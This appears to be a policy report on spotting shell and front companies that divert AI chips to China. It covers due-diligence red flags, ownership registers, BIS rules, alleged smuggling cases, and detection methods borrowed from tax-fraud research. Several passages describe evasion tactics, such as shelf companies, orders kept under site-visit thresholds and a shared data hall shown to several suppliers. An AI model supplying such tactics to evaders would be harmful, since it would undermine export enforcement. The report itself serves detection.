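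| Headquarters and place of use | The seller cannot establish where the chips will go, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Line of business | The company has almost no web presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other one; the consignee is a bank, forwarder or other firm with no obvious need for AI servers |
| Destination | The purchaser is in a country that already requires a licence |
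| Building | The data centre cannot or will not confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space |
| Remote users | A cloud company cannot or will not confirm that its users are not based in China |

BIS also suggests asking new customers for a business licence and a signed certificate that names the end user. Refusal to sign may be a warning sign. The rules forbid sellers to "self-blind" to avoid needing an export licence, so they cannot protect themselves by not asking.

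### Registration date, dormancy and address

BIS advises sellers to check whether a customer registered after, for example, October 2022, when US controls on AI chips began. EIN Presswire's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes a company that fits this pattern, ALX Solutions of El Monte, California. According to the complaint, the two people behind it founded it shortly after the controls began. Prosecutors allege that they exported Nvidia-class GPUs to China without a licence until July 2025.

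Many honest buyers also registered after the October 2022 controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and investors then funded hundreds of new companies that rent out GPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of new buyers work for smugglers, and that 90% of those registered after October 2022, compared with 60% of honest new buyers. A recent registration date then raises the probability that a buyer works for smugglers from 1% to about 1.5%. The real figures may differ, but the date will remain a weak sign as long as most honest new buyers also registered after the controls.

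A shell company usually looks new because it was formed to make the purchase. A front company can be any age, and a smuggler who knows that sellers distrust companies formed after 2022 can buy a shelf company formed in 2019.

A trading history is harder to fake than age, because a shelf company can be registered and left dormant for years before it is sold. A company that has really traded for five years has tax returns, payroll records, old invoices and past customers. The company register often shows when a shelf company has been sold, because the new owner tends to replace the directors, shareholders, name and address within a few weeks. An honest takeover of a small firm produces the same burst of filings, so the chip seller should ask what the company did before the change and confirm the answer with one of its earlier customers.

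A seller needs to know whether a buyer's address is its company secretary's, its own office, or the site where the machines will run. A shell often has only the secretary's address, but so do many honest companies, particularly in Hong Kong and Singapore, where firms that handle company paperwork let large numbers of clients register at their offices. A front has a real office that will pass a visit. Checking addresses therefore mostly catches careless shells, such as a buyer that orders 64 servers for delivery to a flat.

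### Directors, shareholders and ownership registers

Directors' names are easy to obtain in most places but may be of little use in checking a buyer. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign groups routinely hire a local person who may sit on the boards of dozens of unrelated companies. A shell set up for a smuggler will have the same kind of director as a German manufacturer's sales office. A front is more likely to have a director who manages it, but that director may not know who the final customer is.

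Knowing a buyer's shareholders is less useful if they are nominees, who hold the shares for somebody else under a private agreement that the seller never sees. That other person is the beneficial owner. Governments have spent the past decade building registers of beneficial owners, but the registers that matter most for AI chips are of limited help to a seller.

| Place | What anyone can look up | Who can see the beneficial owner |
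|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on the state; a Delaware limited liability company need not list its owners or managers | Since March 2025, companies formed in the US no longer report one |
| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, and whether they are nominees | Public agencies, from a central register |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders | Authorities, from a central register |
| Hong Kong | Directors and shareholders | Law enforcement officers, from a register the company keeps itself |

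The United States came close to having the largest of these registers. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2024, about 32 million companies were to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. The change affected investigators more than chip sellers, who could never have searched the database. An investigator looking into a newly formed Florida company now has to start with subpoenas to banks and formation agents.

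The ownership registers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Malaysia miss some owners because of their thresholds. Singapore and Hong Kong require companies to register anyone who holds more than 25%, and Malaysia anyone who holds at least 20%. If five people each hold 20% of a company, all five belong in the Malaysian register, but in Singapore or Hong Kong only those who control the company in some other way do. The registers also depend mostly on what companies declare, and a smuggler who is prepared to forge a waybill will also lie on an ownership form.

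Because the buyer wants the servers, a seller can demand information that the public cannot. It can require the buyer to provide a copy of its own ownership record, certified by the buyer's lawyer or auditor, as a condition of sale. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends that exporters also use specialised software that searches corporate filings for links to blacklisted companies. She describes this as a screen before export that cannot monitor a buyer afterwards. If the owner sells the company a month after delivery, the servers change hands without being moved, so no waybill records the transfer.

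### Global Shell Games

The easiest way to defeat an ownership check is to buy a company from a firm that never asked who the owner was. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured how easy this is in an experiment described in *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report and a 2014 book. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company and for confidentiality. Under international standards, these firms should establish a customer's identity, normally with certified documents such as a notarised copy of a passport.

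Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so a seller who checks American buyers less carefully may miss shell companies.

The researchers also varied the emails at random. Some came from an ordinary customer, while others suggested a link to corruption or terrorism, quoted the international rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Mentioning the rules did not make providers more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Signs of a link to terrorism deterred many providers, but not all.

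A smuggler needs only one lax provider. If 22% of those who reply ask for no identification, and replies are independent, five replies give a 71% chance of finding at least one such provider (1 − 0.78⁵). The real chance may be lower, because a provider that asks for no identification in its first emails might still want a passport before filing the papers. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong have since introduced ownership registers.

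In a 2017 follow-up that Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote with Brent Allred, providers in rich countries again complied less often than those in tax havens. The three later approached banks on behalf of shell companies in an experiment called *Banking Bad?*, and the banks' replies depended little on how risky the customer looked. The bank finding is more worrying for chip sales, because a shell needs a bank account before it can pay for a server, and sellers tend to assume that the bank has checked its customer.

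### The 50% rule

Even a seller that identifies every owner has to know which owners matter. BIS's Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50% rule, addresses this but is not in force. BIS published it on 30 September 2025, then suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with China. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

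If the 50% Rule returns, it will extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company they own at least half of. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how ownership is counted. Stakes held by different blacklisted parties add up, so if one owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the company is covered. The rule also passes down a chain of companies. If a blacklisted company owns 50% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C, both B and C are covered, even though the blacklisted company's indirect share of C is only 25%. But if it owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C, neither is covered, even though its indirect share of C is 49%.

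A blacklisted company can hold 49% of another company without triggering the rule and still collect nearly half of the profits. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, does not trigger the rule either, though according to National Law Review such ties may justify a closer look. US companies are exempt whoever owns them.

Lawyers disagree about which parts of the rule still apply during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that exporters are still subject to Red Flag 29, a duty to look into listed parties' ownership of a buyer. That seems to conflict with the original notice, in which BIS (2025) suspended "all changes" that the rule had made to the export regulations, because Red Flag 29 was one of those changes. The separate test for AI chips, whether a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters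 in China, has applied throughout and does not require anyone to be on a list.

### Trading history and source of payment

A buyer's line of business is the easiest thing to check. Janford Realtor, an alleged front in Florida accused of buying Nvidia GPUs for China, should have failed this check on its name alone. When the Justice Department announced the charges in November 2025, it said the company had never handled a real-estate transaction. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the four people accused include Mathew Ho, an American who acted as the company's agent, and Tony Li, a Chinese national who allegedly managed it.

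An order for hundreds of data-centre GPUs from an estate agency like Janford conflicts with BIS's advice that a customer's business should fit the goods. But one of Janford's suppliers, Brian Raymond of Alabama, is also among the accused, and his company allegedly received $2 million from Janford. If he was part of the scheme, he would not have wanted to find anything wrong with his customer, however long the checklist. Only a seller further up the chain, such as Raymond's distributor, could have asked who Janford was, and only if it knew that Janford existed.

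Maruccia writes that the group succeeded in shipping at least 50 H200 chips. But according to the Justice Department's announcement, law enforcement stopped those chips, while 400 older A100s had already gone to China. The announcement is more likely to be right about what agents seized.

Payments often reveal more than anything in the company's own file. A seller can compare the names of the buyer, the payer and the consignee. In an ordinary order for a small data centre, all three are the same company or belong to the same corporate group. Prosecutors say ALX Solutions sent at least 21 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which paid it, and that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Earthmade's alleged payments from two Malaysian shipping companies follow a similar pattern.

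Many honest buyers also use someone else's money. A leasing company may pay for servers that a data centre will run, or a corporate group's treasury office in Ireland may pay all the group's bills. An honest buyer should have a contract that explains the arrangement, and the seller can ask to see it. A shell typically has no source of funds other than its principal, a shelf company has an account that was empty until recently, and a front may mix the principal's money with real income from other customers.

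However, a seller sees only the last payment. If a Chinese buyer wires money to a front's account in Florida, and the front then pays its supplier from that account, the supplier's bank statement shows a payment from a Florida company. The front's bank can see both transfers but not the order, so it may not realise that the front is buying controlled chips.

Hao Global, a Texas company, is the clearest of these cases because it ended in a conviction. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 GPUs worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that its investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, had found that Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China. The wider network used straw purchasers,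 buyers who order in their own name for somebody else. They had the chips delivered to US warehouses for relabelling under an invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

An ownership search on Hao Global would have correctly identified Hsu, and Janford's owners were apparently also the people who ran it. A concealed principal needs a purchase agreement with a front, not shares in it, and can pay through an account that the supplier never sees. Ownership checks therefore catch shells better than fronts, and the 50% rule would not have affected either company even if both had been foreign.

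All of these buyers, like Earthmade, were American. US prosecutors find American companies more easily than foreign ones, so these cases may overstate how many fronts are in the United States. Still, an American buyer is exempt from the 50% rule, does not report its beneficial owner and needs no export licence for a domestic purchase. Arnold & Porter advise sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is in the United States, and to consider asking for an end-use certificate.

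### Whether the building could run the servers

AI servers use so much electricity that a buyer who intends to run them needs a suitable building. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), roughly as much as five electric kettles. The number of servers a site can take is

*N* = *A* / (*k* × *p*)

where *A* is the power available, *p* is the power each server needs, and *k* allows for cooling and electrical losses. In a warm climate *k* might be 1.4, so each kilowatt of computing requires another 0.4 kW.

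The invented Malaysian order was for 64 servers, which need 64 × 10.2 = 653 kW, or 653 × 1.4 = 914 kW with cooling. Suppose the operator's landlord has a 1,200 kW connection and other tenants already use 700 kW. The remaining 500 kW can power 500 / (1.4 × 10.2) = 35 servers with cooling. The site couldn't power the other 29, so the seller should ask where they are going.

A buyer may have a good reason for ordering more chips than its site can currently power. The landlord may be adding a second power connection in the spring, or the buyer may have ordered early because delivery takes months. More than half of Malaysia's approved data-centre projects had yet to begin operating in late 2026, and all of them would fail the check if the seller looked only at the power available today. A dated contract with the electricity company would distinguish a site still under construction from a false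 explanation.

A data centre can have enough total power and still be unable to run these servers. Older data halls often supply less than 8 kW to each rack, which is too little for even one of these servers at full load. The cooling system also has to remove all the heat the servers produce, and the newest systems need liquid cooling. BIS recommends a written statement from the data centre that the buyer has permission to operate there and that the site can run this type of server. The seller should request it from the data centre directly, using contact details that don't come from the buyer's paperwork.

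In the Keelung case, the same calculation might have stopped the sale. Flying Tiger ordered 130 B300 servers, which at about 14 kW each would need around 2.5 megawatts (MW) with cooling, and prosecutors say the hall it showed visitors was too small. A shell or newly activated shelf company usually has no hall and must borrow or invent one. A front may have a real hall. It can order 64 servers from each of three suppliers and show them all the same room, and the suppliers won't notice unless they share information about their orders. It can also pass the check with a hall that really is large enough, because the formula estimates what the building could run, not what is installed there.

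The check does not cover resellers, because they do not run what they buy. At Earthmade's alleged price, Hao Global's $160 million would buy about 570 H100 servers, which would need 8 MW. No one would expect a trading company to have a site with that much power, so the seller would have to repeat the check on the reseller's customer. The reseller may not want to name that customer, for fear that the seller will sell to them directly.

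BIS's guidance singles out data centres above 10 MW for extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts can run and cool about 700 H100 servers. The November 2026 limit on computing power that Chinese companies rent is much lower. Four racks of Nvidia's newest GB300 system exceed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The same computing power takes 95 H100 servers, which need about 1.4 MW, so a small data centre can break the new rule while staying well below the older guidance's 10 MW threshold.

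### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the hardest company to judge with these checks because it has a large and visible business. Bloomberg and the New York Times describe it as the biggest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and C4ADS puts its imports at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg counted 136,000 GPUs, which works out to about $34,000 each. That is close to the normal price, so the two figures are at least consistent. Megaspeed rents the computing power to customers, and US prosecutors are investigating whether it also sent chips to China. They had announced no charges by late November 2026.

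Megaspeed would fail a check on company age, as would most of its competitors. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that it began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS looked at the corporate records and describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

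These statements do not necessarily contradict each other. The shareholders could be Singaporean and have business partners, relatives or lenders in China. One known lender is Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remains its largest customer, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. A lender that is also the main customer can have considerable influence without owning any shares. But banks and suppliers finance honest data centres in similar ways, and a large customer sometimes pays in advance to secure capacity.

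Megaspeed does well on most other checks. It has customers, staff, an office and an obvious use for GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that BIS asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and that BIS agents and Singaporean police then visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The visit did not settle the matter, and the Justice Department then took over the case.

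Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that same month. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. The chips may have come from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If the report is right and Nvidia had no such permission, this was a basic failure, because matching a subsidiary to its parent is much easier than finding a hidden owner.

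Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix rents data-centre space and doesn't need a permit to import AI chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Since July 2025, the company has needed a permit to export US chips, and the ministry never issued it one. The ministry is now working with customs officers to find out whether any left the country anyway.

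Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and said on 23 December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it complied with all applicable export controls. In November 2026 it announced an internal investigation, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026). Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no evidence of diversion. The value of that review depends on its independence, and press reports in November 2026 described a personal relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the review, and Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed. An independent investigation for Nvidia is now examining the national security concerns, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

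One innocent explanation for the roughly 50,000 imported GPUs that Nvidia did not find is that they are running at sites it did not visit. This can be checked against electricity bills. If the GPUs are in H100 servers, running them would take around 64 MW, or 89 MW with cooling, and Megaspeed or its landlords would be billed for that power. If there are no such bills, the GPUs are in storage or belong to someone else.

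Even if all 136,000 turn up in Malaysian data centres, Chinese companies could still be using them over the network. Until November 2026 this was widely thought to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything to its customer, so Alibaba had little need to hide. BIS now requires a licence above its new limit, and gave data centres that already served such customers 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain one. These customers therefore have a new reason to conceal who they are.

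The limit is low for a company of Megaspeed's size. If its 86,000 counted GPUs were all H100s, renting less than 1% of their computing power to Chinese companies would be enough to exceed it. To hide that use, a Chinese developer could form a company in Singapore and have it rent the GPUs, or go through a reseller of cloud services. The chips would stay at the location listed in the paperwork, and the buyer would pass every check on its address, building and power supply.

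The information chip sellers collect on how a foreign data centre checks its customers must now cover whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", which is close to how Megaspeed began. A data centre that rents to a stranger therefore faces the same questions about age, ownership and money as the seller did, but it can't measure the customer's power supply, because a customer who only rents computing power needs no building.

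## Finding shell companies from patterns across many sales

A buyer can show several suppliers the same data hall and, without any of them noticing, order more servers than the hall can run. If the hall has power for 70 H100 servers and four distributors each sell the buyer 32, the orders add up to 128. Only someone with all four distributors' records could see that total, and the law may not let anyone combine them.

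Sellers' rules can give smugglers a reason to keep orders small. In the Keelung case, orders of eight or more servers required a site visit. Ten shell companies that each ordered seven would get 70 servers, with 560 GPUs, without a single visit. One order for seven servers looks normal in a seller's books, but an unusually large number of orders for exactly seven would stand out in the combined records. Some honest buyers probably also order seven to avoid a visit.

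Combined records can also reveal companies that keep buying chips they never seem to use or sell. An analyst adds up a company's purchases from all sellers, then subtracts the servers it has resold to named customers and those installed at a known site. If a reseller has bought 200 servers, has resold 120 to named customers and has no data hall, the other 80 should be in its warehouse. That is plausible for a month or two but not after a year, because AI servers lose value quickly and few resellers can afford to keep them in boxes.

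### Companies, people and addresses as a network

To find connected buyers, investigators turn the records into a network. Each company, person, address, phone number, bank account and consignment is a point, and each documented connection is a line between two points. A line might show that a person is a director of a company, that an account paid for a consignment, or that a consignment went to an address.

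Most of the work is deciding which records refer to the same thing. One distributor may write "Unit 5, Block B" and another "B-05", and a director's family name may come first in one file and last in the other. Company registration numbers and server serial numbers avoid this problem, which comes up constantly with names. An analyst who merges the records of two people called Tan Wei Ming will link unrelated companies.

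Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, each buy 16 servers, each from a different distributor. A and B have the same director. B's and C's orders are paid for from the same Hong Kong bank account, and C and D have their servers delivered to the same warehouse unit. A and D have nothing in common, but they are linked through B and C, and the four companies have bought 64 servers in total.

A link between buyers is weaker evidence when many honest companies share it. If 1% of companies in a city use the same company secretary's office as their address, 1,000 buyers from that city will include about ten of them. Those ten form 45 linked pairs, all of which could be coincidence. A shared professional director is similarly weak evidence in Singapore. Unrelated companies rarely share a mobile number or a bank account, so those links deserve more attention.

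The analyst would first check that the shared Hong Kong account paid for both orders, and ask the distributors whether B and C had explained why. The account might belong to a leasing company, which would have contracts with both and probably other customers. If B and C have no such explanation, the analyst would ask the warehouse who collected C's servers. The analyst would also look for the servers' serial numbers in export declarations and warranty records, because the shared account is only a reason to investigate and evidence of diversion has to come from the goods.

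The search also needs a stopping rule. If every company has links to ten others, three steps can reach 1,000 companies, and a large freight forwarder links most of the companies in the trade. Analysts therefore usually ignore links through banks, big forwarders and company secretaries unless other evidence supports them. A link through a small forwarder is more informative. Prosecutors say that Earthmade and ALX Solutions both dealt with shipping companies in Malaysia, and an analyst with both sets of records could check whether they had any of those companies in common.

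CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written soon after the October 2022 chip controls, gives the example of a supposed Eastern European tractor manufacturer with the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. A database designed to analyze networks could detect this match automatically. According to CSIS, BIS analysts at the time worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and the government databases they relied on routinely crashed. CSIS recommended spending $25 million a year on better technology and the staff to use it, and expected analysts to become five to ten times as productive. That gain seems optimistic for AI chips because the database could only connect sales records that BIS has.

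### Many small shells or a few cloud companies

The patterns an analyst should look for depend on how smugglers buy. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describes two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale and estimates what each might achieve in 2025. In one, smugglers set up shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. In the other, they run a few real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send most of the GPUs to China.

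| | Many shell companies | A few cloud-company fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Distributors | Nvidia and server makers |
| GPUs smuggled in 2025 (95% interval) | 1,500 (10–190,000) | 14,000 (900–210,000) |
| Computing power lost per dollar spent | 20% | 3% |
| What combined records might show | Small orders linked by directors, payers or warehouses | Purchases larger than the company's sites can hold |

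The shells get less computing power per dollar because smuggling costs make up a larger share of each small order, but they face less scrutiny. Grunewald and Aird found that buyers who go through a distributor usually have little or no contact with Nvidia, whereas those who deal with a server maker also have to talk to Nvidia, which decides who gets scarce chips.

A network search works well against shell companies because whoever manages them all will be tempted to reuse directors, accounts and warehouses. It would do little to catch a cloud company that buys everything in its own name. Comparing that company's purchases with its installed machines and electricity bills would work better.

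The shell scenario may also require records from fewer companies than it seems to. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird counted three Nvidia distributors for data-centre products in Singapore and two in Malaysia. Those distributors' five sales ledgers would have covered their orders in both countries, but not sales by server makers or by resellers further down the supply chain.

Cases since 2023 suggest that both methods exist and that large buyers account for most of the known volume. Megaspeed is the closest match to the cloud scenario if the suspicions about it are right, though it denies them. The roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites are more than three times the central estimate for all cloud fronts. By contrast, the 50 shipments that C4ADS found were worth about one server each on average. Small shells may have a bigger share than Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions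 suggests. Megaspeed and the US Supermicro case dominate that list, but reporters and prosecutors have good reason to pursue the largest cases.

Several cases fit neither scenario. Hao Global's network used straw purchasers, much as in the shell scenario, but these purchasers bought inside the United States. Flying Tiger allegedly had help from employees at its suppliers. Grunewald and Aird had mentioned that an insider might ignore warning signs for a bribe or a promotion. An insider can also falsify the seller's records before anyone combines them.

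Their overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, assuming smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments added no countermeasures. Epoch AI's median for that year, 280,000 chips, is above that interval. Epoch's figure is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, smuggling was much easier than it looked in 2023.

### Bogus firms in Delhi

Tax authorities have far more experience finding fake companies in transaction records. Under a value added tax (VAT), a firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases. The seller and buyer each report the same transaction, but the seller wants to report less income and the buyer wants to report more purchases, so their interests conflict. A fake firm removes that conflict, much as a front company does when it signs for a delivery of chips.

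*Who is Bogus?* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2018) gives an example of how a false invoice reduces tax. A copper producer that sells $60 of copper owes tax on $60. It obtains a false invoice for $41 from a bogus firm, which reduces its taxable amount to $19. The bogus firm reports $40 of purchases of its own, so it owes tax on $1. The government now taxes $20 instead of $60, and the two firms share the saving.

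The researchers had the VAT returns of every registered firm in Delhi, which listed each firm's sales to and purchases from other registered firms. Tax inspectors had already caught several hundred bogus firms. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees built from random parts of the data, to rank the other firms by how closely they resembled the ones already caught. The model used each firm's own figures, such as tax paid as a share of turnover, and those of its trading partners.

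| Rank by suspicion | Firms | Known bogus firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 400 | 305 | 76% |
| 401–800 | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| 801–1,200 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 1,201–2,500 | 1,300 | 29 | 2% |
| All others | 313,229 | 132 | 0.04% |

Known bogus firms made up only 0.17% of the total, but they appeared in the top 400 at about 450 times that rate. For the test, the researchers hid each firm's status from the model during scoring, then checked the scores against the tax authority's list rather than inspecting the firms.

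In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the model could have found bogus firms before the authority did. They went back to six earlier dates, gave the model only what officials knew then, and counted how many of its top 400 firms the authority later caught. The share was between 24% and 39% at the first four dates, then fell to 12% and 2%, probably because the data ended before officials had caught many of the remaining firms. For planning inspections, 24% to 39% is a more realistic hit rate than 76%. *Who's bogus?* (2018), the conference paper on this work, estimates that acting on the model could have recovered $40 million in revenue.

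Bogus firms tended to have an ordinary ratio of tax to turnover, which should worry anyone designing a chip warning system. Mahajan and colleagues infer that the firms avoided extreme values because they knew officials looked for them.

The researchers later field-tested a model in an unnamed Indian state (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024, *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*). Inspectors visited firms the model had flagged, while a randomly chosen group of firms went uninspected for comparison. The model was accurate at finding firms that did not exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations the department cancelled or the tax it recovered. The researchers blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. More generally, an accurate list of suspect firms adds little if officials would have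 found the same firms anyway, or if nobody acts on it.

Indian officials report better results. In The Week's *Bogus billing scam of Rs 1 500 cr unearthed in Punjab* (2025), Punjab's finance minister says one firm had bought 1.63 billion rupees of supplies from more than 60 bogus firms over two years. He credits 15 data-analysis modules developed with IIT Hyderabad, an engineering university, and a scheme that awards prizes to consumers who upload their receipts. The minister is praising his own department, so his account is weak evidence that the modules work. The receipt scheme is still interesting because it rewards buyers for creating a second record of each sale.

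### Ghost firms in Ecuador

Ecuador's tax authority pursued the fake firms' customers. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) examines 811 "ghost firms" that sold false receipts. Officials had listed suspected firms using audits, whistle-blowers and tax records, looking especially for firms that reported little or no income but appeared as large suppliers in other firms' tax returns. They tried to contact each suspected firm, published the names of those they could not reach, and let any firm prove that it existed. About 7% of the suspected firms came off the list during this process.

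Ghosts were common. In 2015, more than 7,000 firms, or about 5% of potential customers, claimed deductions for purchases from at least one of them. These purchases made up an average of 14% of the value those customers deducted. They also looked different from the same customers' other purchases:

- December had more than twice as many as an average month in the first half of the year, when firms did not yet know how much profit they wanted to hide.
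- 6.5% were for multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of purchases from regular firms.
- Many were just below $5,000, the amount above which Ecuador requires payment through the financial system.

The tax authority did not know about these patterns when it drew up its list, so they are additional evidence that the firms were fake. In chip sales, a surplus of seven-server orders would be a pattern similar to the cluster below $5,000.

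From 2016 the authority emailed the ghosts' customers and gave them ten business days to correct their returns. Carrillo and colleagues analysed 2,382 notices sent to 1,589 companies. Within 90 days, companies had responded to 25% of the notices by reducing the costs they claimed. The corrected returns added $20.6 million in tax, more than $44,000 per company that responded. Sending the emails cost almost nothing. Carrillo and colleagues found no sign that the customers went out of business.

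The approach worked because the customers were established firms with something to lose, whereas ghost firms can vanish and reappear under other names. In chip smuggling, the customers who matter most are in China, where US authorities cannot make them correct anything. But the distributors, banks, forwarders and data centres that dealt with the shell stay in place. If three shells bought from the same distributor, BIS could ask it to review its other customers and explain how it checked them. Unlike the Ecuadorian firms, the distributor might be innocent, so the request should not read like an accusation.

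### Scoring a buyer

With few known cases to learn from, an analyst can combine the evidence about a chip buyer by hand. The usual method starts with the odds that any buyer works for smugglers and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is

*L* = (share of smugglers' companies with this sign) / (share of honest companies with this sign)

Suppose 1% of buyers work for smugglers, so the odds that a given buyer does are 1 to 99. One buyer registered recently, has no trading history and has unconfirmed deliveries, signs that multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 10 respectively. If the signs are independent, together they raise the odds to 120 to 99, a probability of 55%. These numbers are invented, and a factor of 4 for recent registration needs a stricter test than registration after October 2022. Registration in the six months before the first order might be strict enough.

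Recent registration and a lack of trading history are not independent, because a new company has had little time to trade. If 75% of smugglers' companies have both signs, compared with 15% of honest ones, the two signs together multiply the odds by 5, not 12. With the unconfirmed deliveries included, the odds are 50 to 99 and the probability falls to 34%.

| Evidence | Probability if all signs are independent | Probability if age and history overlap |
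|---|---|---|
| Recent registration and no trading history | 11% | 5% |
| Unconfirmed deliveries only | 9% | 9% |
| All three signs | 55% | 34% |

The delivery evidence matters most here. It has the largest factor and little to do with a company's age, so it adds information that the other signs do not. It also concerns what happened to the goods, which a new company can demonstrate by showing an inspector its servers, even though it can't change its age.

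Among 1,000 buyers, ten would be working for smugglers. Seven or eight of these would be recently registered with no trading history, but so would about 149 honest companies. If 30% of smugglers' companies have unconfirmed deliveries, compared with 3% of honest ones (which gives the factor of 10), selecting only the companies with both signs would leave about two smugglers' companies and four or five honest ones. An inspector could visit all of them in a week or two.

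However, the score now misses about eight of the ten. Even a new buyer with no history would score under 4% if it had a signed receipt for every server, as Flying Tiger allegedly did.

All the probabilities depend on the starting figure of 1%, which nobody has measured. If only one buyer in 1,000 works for smugglers, the same three signs give a probability of about 5% instead of 34%. The ranking of buyers stays the same, so the scores are more reliable for deciding which companies to visit first than for judging whether a company is guilty.

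### Companies that nobody has inspected

The factors are also uncertain. Delhi's tax authority had caught more than 500 bogus firms, whereas the public chip cases involve far fewer buyers, most of whom have not been convicted. If eight out of ten known smugglers' companies had registered recently, the true share among all smugglers' companies could be from about 44% to 97%. If 20% of honest companies had also registered recently, the factor would be between 2.2 and 4.9.

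Collecting more cases does not help if they all come from the same kind of search. As Mahajan, Mittal and Reich explain in *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (2019), Delhi's tax authority recorded the firms it cancelled but not those it inspected and found to be genuine. A firm with no cancellation on record could therefore be honest, or bogus and not yet caught. The researchers at first treated all such firms as legitimate, so correctly flagging an uncaught bogus firm looked like an error.

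Selective inspection can make one group of companies look riskier than another when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 new chip buyers and 1,000 old ones each include ten that work for smugglers. If inspectors visit half the new companies but only 5% of the old ones, and recognise every smuggler's company they visit, they will catch on average about five in the new group and 0.5 in the old group. A model trained on those results would rate new companies as ten times as risky, and inspectors who followed its ratings would go back to the new companies.

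To avoid this, officials can record every visit, including those that clear a company, and choose some of the companies they visit at random. Mahajan and colleagues proposed inspecting firms across the whole range of scores. For chips, if 300 random visits found three smugglers' companies, officials would estimate the starting probability at about 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. Although 300 visits is a lot for three discoveries, the estimate would replace a guess that affects every score.

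### Replacement firms and honest newcomers

Former US officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one can take years. Closing a shell after its first large order may therefore do little harm to the smuggler, who already has the servers. Mahajan and colleagues expected fraudsters to respond to better targeting by creating bogus firms faster, so a model would need regular retraining.

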